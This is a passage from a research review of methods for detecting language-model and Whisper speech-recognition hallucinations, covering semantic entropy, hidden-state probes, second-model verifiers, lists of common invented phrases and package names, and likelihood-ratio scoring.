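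In long answers, one invented detail can make the next look consistent. If a model has just written that somebody was born in Warsaw, it may confidently add that the person studied there too. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest model, entropy averaged 0.255 nats on the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 nats on the claims that followed, a drop of 34%. For the other three, the drop was 28 to 33%.

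The comparison doesn't establish Chakrabarti's claim that the detector is blind to these later claims. It covers only unsupported claims, and a detector's success depends on how they differ from supported ones. If entropy also fell for supported claims later in an answer, the detector might separate the two kinds just as well. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one overall, but the ratio fell from 6.0 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the largest. Asking about each claim in a new session, as Agrawal and colleagues did for authors, would at least keep the first invention from influencing the next answer.

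### Whether repeated errors are common values

If self-consistent errors were mostly default values, a list of known defaults could catch many of the errors that sampling misses. None of these studies tests this directly. Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes of these errors, misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training, but do not establish either. They did not count which wrong answers recurred across questions.

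The closest evidence is the link Wang and colleagues found between repeated answers and associations in Wikipedia. They measured the association between a question and an answer by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. Specific associations therefore score higher than common values. Suppose an obscure composer appears in four articles and a small village in four, and two articles mention both. The score is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If London appears in 200,000 articles, including all four about the composer, its score is only 0.00002. If a model named London for every unknown composer, its answers would fall in the group with the weakest associations, where Wang and colleagues found the least agreement. Their result ties repeated answers to associations like the one between Tukey and data analysis, and does not support a general drift toward frequent values.

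The same study shows that such associations weaken several kinds of detectors. On the synthetic biographies, the researchers tested perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention-based score and a probe of hidden states, all of which did worse as the link between surname and detail grew stronger. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when the link was stronger, for models of every size from 100 million to a billion parameters. On real SimpleQA questions, the researchers tested two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, and most detectors scored barely above chance for the answers with the strongest links. For GPT-5, they measured only the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its answers.

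Wang and colleagues also prove a limit in a simplified setting. They divide the possible inputs into one region where a surface feature predicts the label 99% of the time and another where both labels are equally likely. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two labels. As the training data grows, certain models that memorise every example but still generalise approach a confidence of 0.98 on new inputs in the first region and 0 in the second. A fixed threshold below 0.98 would miss guesses in the first region, which corresponds to concentrated fallbacks, and flag those in the second, which corresponds to spread-out ones. But 99% of the missed guesses would be right, so the result matters less to someone who only needs a true answer than to someone who needs to know whether the answer has support.

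Models sometimes give confident wrong answers about facts they know. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified facts that three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reliably gave when asked directly. They then reworded the prompts and found confident wrong answers in 9 to 43% of cases. To check that the models knew these facts, they adjusted the models' internal states during the answer. This removed up to 22% of the errors where the model had shown that it knew the fact, and less than 8% of the errors where it had not.

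Changing the language can have a similar effect. Datta and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but named one wrong town in Hindi and another in Bengali. Repeating the question in Hindi might never have revealed the mistake, but asking once in English would have. Answers that change with the wording or language suggest that the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it. They don't prove this, because a model without the fact can also change its guess when the question is reworded or translated.

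### Probes of hidden states

A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called hidden states. To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states for answers already marked right or wrong and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Cho and colleagues used the hidden state from a single layer at the last token of each answer. They found that a simpler rule works about as well. It reduces each state to a few dimensions, averages the states for right answers and for wrong answers separately, and labels a new answer according to which average its state is closer to.

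On TruthfulQA, their probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2-7B, the probe scored 0.94, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. This suggests that even when a model's samples all repeat a popular myth, its hidden states may contain information that distinguishes the myth from the truth. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the advantage mostly disappeared because asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true already scored between 0.93 and 0.95.

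One of those sets was SciQ, where Tan and colleagues asked a similar model the same kind of question and found much lower scores, 0.62 on self-consistent errors and 0.76 on inconsistent ones. The difference probably comes from the wrong answers each team used. Cho and colleagues used answers written in advance, many of which a model would never produce, while Tan and colleagues used the model's own errors, which are plausible to it. Scores on prepared answers are therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would catch a model's own inventions.

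Probes also depend heavily on their training examples. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other sets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which has a different format, the scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 there, so the information was present but in a different form. Training on several sets together raised the average on unfamiliar questions to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested.

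Datta and colleagues found that probes also beat SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe trained only on English did poorly in the other languages. Simhi and colleagues improved results by 1 to 5% when they trained a probe specifically on confident errors about facts the model had learned. Training a probe on known default values might similarly improve its detection of defaults, but would require labelled examples, much as a list of defaults does. Outsiders also can't use probes on most commercial models because their developers don't give access to hidden states.

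### Checks by a second model

Since Llama 3.1 70B rarely repeated Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues used a second model as a verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's hidden states scores the answer. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model. The combination raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B (last row of the earlier table).

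Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family, but in their results size seems to matter more than family. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama. Verifiers of about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama. Changing family added about 0.01 at each size, while using the larger verifier added more than 0.03.

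Other studies report much more overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although no public statement links the two models. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

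These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they have different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model answers 60 of those questions correctly, varies its answers on 28, and is consistently wrong on 12, giving the same wrong answer as the first model on 10 of them. The overlap is 10% of the first model's errors, but 83% of the questions both models get consistently wrong. Multiple choice also raises agreement, since two models that guess evenly among three wrong options will match a third of the time, while two models guessing a birthday freely would almost never match by chance.

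The smaller figure is more relevant to detection, because a second model can help whenever it doesn't repeat the error. The higher figures matter when nobody knows which model is right and people rely on a vote. In the Colombian test, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors and giving weaker models an equal vote each explain part of the gap.

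*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that they all got wrong. If the models guessed randomly among nine wrong options, the most popular wrong answer should attract about 23% of them. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. A misleading question or an error in the answer key seems a more likely cause of this agreement than a default shared by 37 models.

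Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the errors are independent, both accept 4%. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. So a more accurate checker can help more than a more independent one.

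Their experiments with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters fit this. When they read the models' judgements with one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, yet shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. However, the models judged fixed claims, so the experiments don't measure how often two models would invent the same value when asked an open question.

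Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. For a birthday, the claims could be that it falls in the first half of the year and that it falls in the second. But if both models give 1 January as the birthday of a person born in autumn, each will accept the first claim and reject the second, and the test will miss their shared error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this kind of consistent error became more common when they trained probes on both claims of each pair.

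A second model should help most with defaults that are specific to the first, such as the name it usually gives an unknown company's chief executive. It will help less where models have the same defaults, as when Churilov's five models all invented the same package names.

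## Trials of detectors based on known default values

The clearest trial of a list of default values comes from speech recognition, where researchers can guarantee that a model has nothing to transcribe by playing it a recording without speech.

### A list of phrases nobody said

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, generates its transcripts with a component that works much like a language model. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of silence, noise, animals and other sounds without speech. It produced words for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common phrases made up half. Others, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", apparently came from video subtitles in the training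 data.

Of the 41,231 different outputs Whisper produced, only 1,270 appeared more than once. Those 1,270 made up 67% of all outputs, counting repeats, so a list of every repeated phrase would still have missed a third of the inventions.

To build their list, Barański and colleagues kept phrases that appeared more than four times and were improbable in ordinary English, with a log probability below −10 under a simple model of Wikipedia text. Together, these conditions roughly select for a high likelihood ratio, since the phrases are common among inventions and rare elsewhere. "Thanks for watching" scored −13.32 and stayed on the list. "Thank you", the most common output, scored −9.22 and was left out because people say it so often. The 15 most common outputs made up 53% of the total, but only four of them met the second condition, and those four made up 14%.

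The second condition is crude because a phrase's probability falls with every added word, so almost any long sentence passes. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" scored −28.97, although people do say it. Wikipedia is also a poor guide to speech. It rarely contains "thanks for watching", but many online videos end with those words, so a service that transcribes such videos would need a different list.

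For the test, the researchers took 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds they hadn't used to build the list. They then cleaned the transcripts by removing repeated fragments and phrases that were on the list. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words.

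| Method | Word error rate, sounds before or after speech | Word error rate, sounds also overlapping speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Weaker speech detector first | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Removing repetitions and listed phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Better speech detector first | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Better speech detector, then removal | 6.5% | 9.4% |

A speech detector finds the parts of a recording that contain a voice, so that Whisper transcribes only those. The better detector outperformed the list, but using both worked slightly better than using the detector alone.

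Barański and colleagues didn't test the list and the removal of repetitions separately, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the list. Removing repetitions may have produced most of it, since 71% of the transcripts they counted as hallucinated contained repeated fragments before any processing, and a repeated fragment can add many words.

They also report that no hallucinations remained after removal, but this result is circular. They counted a transcript as hallucinated if it contained a repetition or a listed phrase, and the method had deleted both. The word error rate after removal, 17.1%, is more informative. Whisper had transcribed every recording correctly before the sounds were added, so the hallucination count must have missed many errors.

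Changing the recording's length would often have exposed these inventions. When the researchers cut or extended 200 clips, Whisper reproduced its original text in only 18 to 31% of the cases where it still produced words. Repeating the transcription on the unchanged recording would not have exposed them, because the researchers set the temperature to zero.

### Retests on other recordings

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) merged the results of Barański and colleagues with two other public collections into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The test used 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice. When Whisper large-v3 produced text for these recordings, the text exactly matched a phrase on the list 53.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a smaller version called turbo. For recordings from the same source that contained speech, the match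 rate was roughly 18 to 22%.

These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 to 3 for large-v3 and 3.3 to 4 for turbo. Suppose 5% of recordings contain no speech, and the list matches 54% of their transcripts and 20% of the rest. Only about one match in eight would then come from a recording without speech. Zolkepli concludes that the list works only when the audio is already known to be blank. But if a speech detector has already established that nobody is speaking, the software can discard any text, and the list is useful only for catching the detector's mistakes.

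Both match rates are uncertain. Most of the recordings came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips that also supplied most of the sounds behind the original list. Some of the same clips may therefore have been used both to build the list and to test it, which would make the list look better than it is. On the other hand, Zolkepli collected recordings on which a model had failed, so some of the matches on speech may also be inventions, and matches should be rarer in ordinary speech.

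In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) tested a much smaller list, which they built from 1,200 clips, and it did badly. They counted how often any text remained after filtering. On three collections of sounds without speech, the rate fell from 44.25% to 38.75%, from 76.08% to 75.41% and from 21.35% to 18.11%. A speech detector reduced the average across the three from 47% to 5.24%. The test shows that a list made from a few recordings can barely lower the rate on others. It doesn't show whether the original list would have failed too, because they did not use it.

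### Scores that correct for common answers

A fixed list treats a value as equally suspect whatever the question. A more flexible method measures how common an answer is for each type of question. It compares the probability that a model gives an answer to the real question with the probability it gives the same answer when a placeholder replaces the person or thing in the question:

score = ln [P(answer given the real question) ÷ P(answer given the placeholder question)]

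Suppose a model gives London a probability of 0.30 as a named person's birthplace. If it gives London 0.28 for a placeholder person, the score is 0.07. The name made almost no difference, so the answer is probably a guess. If London gets only 0.01 for the placeholder, the score is 3.4, so the name made London much more likely.

This score is a form of pointwise mutual information. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines that measure as the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability given the question to its probability without the question. In principle, the placeholder score could catch defaults that semantic entropy misses. If a model gives 1 January a probability of 0.99 for every unknown person, the score is zero, which marks the date as a guess.

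The score can also mislead because a name can change the answer even when the model has no information about the person. In the earlier birthplace example, a model that uses surnames well gives Warsaw a probability of 0.80 for an unknown Kowalski and 0.20 for people in general, so the guess scores 1.39. If the same model has learned that someone was born in London, and gives London a probability of 0.95 for that person and 0.50 for people in general, the score is only 0.64. A detector that flagged low scores would flag the learned fact before the guess. Using another Polish surname as the placeholder would fix the Kowalski score, but the user would have to know which cues the model relies on.

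*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) gives a similar example with a real question. When asked which Dutch city has the government's headquarters, a model may favor Amsterdam because it is the largest city, but the right answer is The Hague. The Hague is a very unlikely answer when the question doesn't say whose headquarters are meant, so dividing by that probability raises its score relative to Amsterdam's.

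Goel tested the idea by having the method pick from the several right and wrong answers that TruthfulQA supplies for each question. The placeholder was just a question mark. For LLaMA-2 7B, the answer with the highest ratio was right 58% of the time, compared with 34% for the most probable answer. On questions about easily confused people, using the ratio raised accuracy from 4% to 74%.

Much of the overall gain may come from correcting for length. Longer answers have lower probabilities, and dividing by the placeholder probability largely cancels this out. Averaging the log probability over the answer's tokens, which also corrects for length, gave LLaMA-2 7B an accuracy of 54%. Using the placeholder instead raised accuracy by four percentage points for that model, four for the 13-billion-parameter version and seven for the largest.

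TruthfulQA also favours any method that avoids common answers, because its questions are designed so that the likely answer is wrong. Goel noticed that giving more weight to an answer's rarity could raise accuracy further, although a method that used rarity alone would ignore the question. On two ordinary common-sense tests, the ratio made little difference or helped modestly in most cases.

The method greatly reduced accuracy in some categories. On the misinformation questions, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. The right answer to many of these questions is "I have no comment", which gets a low score because it is about as likely after one question as after another. A detector based on this score might also score "I don't know" too low.

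Hoffmann and colleagues show why correcting for common answers can lower accuracy. They had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, choose among answers without seeing the question. It was right 57.0% of the time on a test with four options and 73.2% on one with two. The right answers were often more probable even without the question, so correcting for this removes a useful clue. When they compared scoring methods on a smaller model, the average log probability per token did best on most tests. They still recommend either mutual information or a comparison with the answer-only result, because they wanted to measure whether a model uses the question.

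None of these experiments tested whether a low score reveals an invented answer. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) applies the idea to detection by comparing the probability of an answer to a question about a medical image with and without the image. It treats a difference near zero as a sign that the model is relying on what is usual. This method would suit the altered pictures of three-legged chickens, where models answered "two" regardless of the image. But a model that correctly counts two legs in an ordinary photograph may also show almost no difference, because it would have said "two" without the image.

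### Combining commonness with entropy

No published trial appears to compare a score for how common a value is with semantic entropy on factual details, or to combine the two. The nearest substitute is a test by Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*. They labelled 18,785 words and short phrases in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and 15% of the words and phrases were hallucinated. Numbers were wrong more often than most other kinds of word, at 36.2%.

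They then had other models read the biographies and score each word. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, plain probability and token entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57. A method called Focus, which corrects for common words, reached 0.78. It first multiplies each possible word's probability by its inverse document frequency, a number that is higher for words found in fewer documents, and rescales the results to add up to one:

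corrected p = p × rarity ÷ (sum of p × rarity over all possible words)

Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and their rarity scores are 2 and 6. The corrected probabilities are 0.25 for the common word and 0.75 for the rare one. Focus computes uncertainty from these corrected values, so the common word is rated as more uncertain than before.

However, the correction does little when a model strongly favors one answer. If the common word starts at a probability of 0.99 and the rare one at 0.01, the common word's corrected probability is still 0.97. At a probability of 1, the correction changes nothing, so although Focus uses both commonness and entropy, this formula can't reveal a default that the model always gives.

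The improvement from 0.57 to 0.78 may also have little to do with common values. Focus scores every word except keywords as zero, and Yeh and colleagues labelled neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so this step alone raises the AUROC. Focus also uses the scores of earlier words to raise those of later ones. Yeh and colleagues did not test these parts separately. At its best setting, Focus caught 66% of the hallucinated items, but only 38% of its flags were right, which implies that it flagged about 19% of the correct items. The study left out semantic entropy because it doesn't produce a score for each word.

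*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) describes an older method that steers a summarization model away from generic words when its next-word predictions are uncertain. The method subtracts the log probability that a word would have without the source document, but only when the model's entropy is above a threshold. A detector for repeated defaults would need to apply the correction when entropy is low, because that is when the model gives these common values.

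### Package names

Two recent detectors for invented software packages do more than check whether a name exists. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes one that gives each warning a probability that the package is hallucinated. The program looks up each package in PyPI and assigns 0.98 if the name isn't there. A recently registered package with no listed author gets 0.30, a value the researchers chose by judgement.

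They express these starting values as beta distributions, which work like counts of earlier cases. The 0.30 corresponds to 3 bad packages and 7 good ones. If a reviewer finds that the next flagged package is legitimate, the counts become 3 and 8, and the probability falls to 0.27. After 20 such findings it would be 3 ÷ 30, or 0.10. (The paper gives 0.13.)

The researchers tested the program on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. They found no invented packages in the 1,134 pieces written for realistic tasks. All 244 hallucinated cases came from prompts about obscure or made-up libraries. Checking the registration details added ten flags, all for two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. Both exist, so the researchers counted all ten as false positives, and precision fell from 95.6% to 91.5%. The prompts had also named these packages, so the models hadn't invented them.

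The test can't show whether the program improves on a registry lookup, because the right answers also came from a registry lookup. Hillah and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the extra flags could matter if an attacker has registered a name that models often invent. Their program doesn't consider how typical a name is of models' inventions, but a list of typical invented names could be added as another clue. If names on the list were ten times as common among hallucinated packages as among legitimate ones, and this clue were independent of the registration details, a match would raise the probability that a package is hallucinated from 0.30 to 0.81.

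The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) does use features of the name, such as whether it contains words like "super", "magic" or "helper", and how close it is to one of 15,000 popular package names. Together, eight such features carried only 18% of the weight in the classifier's decisions. The other 82% came from the number of listed maintainers and whether the package had a link to GitHub, a site that hosts code. A simple rule based on those two facts had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the full classifier. The form of the name therefore added nothing measurable in this test, but the test sets were tiny, with between 2 and 12 hallucinated names for each model.

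Raj and Sahu also report that half of the 179 names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, so a registry lookup alone would have missed them. That probably overstates the danger, because at least 54 of those 90 flags were for import names of well-known packages, such as "pil", "faiss" and "skimage". If the flagged code only imported them, it may have been correct.

### Digits in invented research data

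Lists of defaults can also cover digits. Miryam Naddaf's 2023 *Nature* article, *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis*, describes patient records that researchers had GPT-4 invent to show how easily someone could fake a clinical trial. The records compared two operations for an eye disease. At *Nature*'s request, biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the records for signs of fabrication and found that too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8.

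About a fifth of ages should end in 7 or 8. If the share in an invented data set were 30%, the likelihood ratio for a single age with one of those endings would be only 1.5, but by the NIST formula, a sample of about 110 ages would be enough to detect the excess. That calculation assumes that the examiner chose 7 and 8 in advance. There are 45 possible pairs of digits, so in genuine data some pair will often look too frequent by chance. The last digits of genuine ages can also be uneven, because people who are unsure of their age tend to round it to a multiple of 5 or 10.

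Wilkinson and Lu also found problems unrelated to common values by comparing columns. Many patients' names didn't fit their recorded sex, and their eye measurements before surgery showed no correlation with those afterwards. The digits in the eye-imaging results looked normal, so a digit test on those results alone would not have flagged the data.

This was also a single data set from a 2023 model. A language model that writes numbers directly may favour certain digits, as models did in the arithmetic tests. But a model can also write a short program that draws the data from any distribution, and the digits would then look natural unless the program was badly written.

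### False alarms, new models and evasion

False alarms affect people who really have a listed name or say a listed phrase. Zolkepli found a similar problem in models trained to stay silent when nobody speaks. One of them, a version of Whisper tuned for Malay, produced words for only 8.5% of the recordings without speech. But when a voice really spoke phrases from the list, the model recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary Whisper large-v3.

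Adding spoken examples of the listed phrases to the training data improved this trade-off. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these synthesised examples. In 32 pairs, the examples raised the share of spoken phrases that the model recovered, and in 31 they also lowered the share of real recordings without speech for which it produced words. The version that Zolkepli rates best produced words for 47.8% of the recordings without speech, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its error rate on English audiobooks rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1%. A similar approach for names would train a model both on questions where the default name is right and on questions where the model should answer "I don't know".

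Lists also go out of date, as the changing names in successive versions of Claude suggest. When a model uses a default less often, a list misses more inventions, but its flags can remain reliable. If the share of invented experts called Elena Vasquez falls from 66% to 10%, a search for her name finds 85% fewer of them. As long as the name is much rarer than that among real experts, most of the experts it flags will still be invented. Lists of genuine values can also become outdated. Raj and Sahu warn that their classifier would treat a new, legitimate package as suspicious for months, until its name reached the list of popular packages.

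Anyone who knows what a list contains can easily evade it. A person who publishes invented experts can replace "Elena Vasquez" with a name from a phone book, or tell the model not to use common AI names. An existence check would still catch the renamed expert, who doesn't work at the stated institution either, but it would miss a package that an attacker has registered. Raj and Sahu's two-fact rule is meant to catch such packages, but they note that an attacker could supply convincing registration details, and they didn't test this.

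A good registry makes a list of defaults largely unnecessary, but a list can still help when a person has to do each check. In the earlier calculation, about 10 of the 12 birthdays on 1 January were fabricated, compared with a fifth of all the birthdays. A fact-checker with time to check 12 birthdays would find about 10 fabricated ones by starting with those on 1 January, but only two or three by picking at random.
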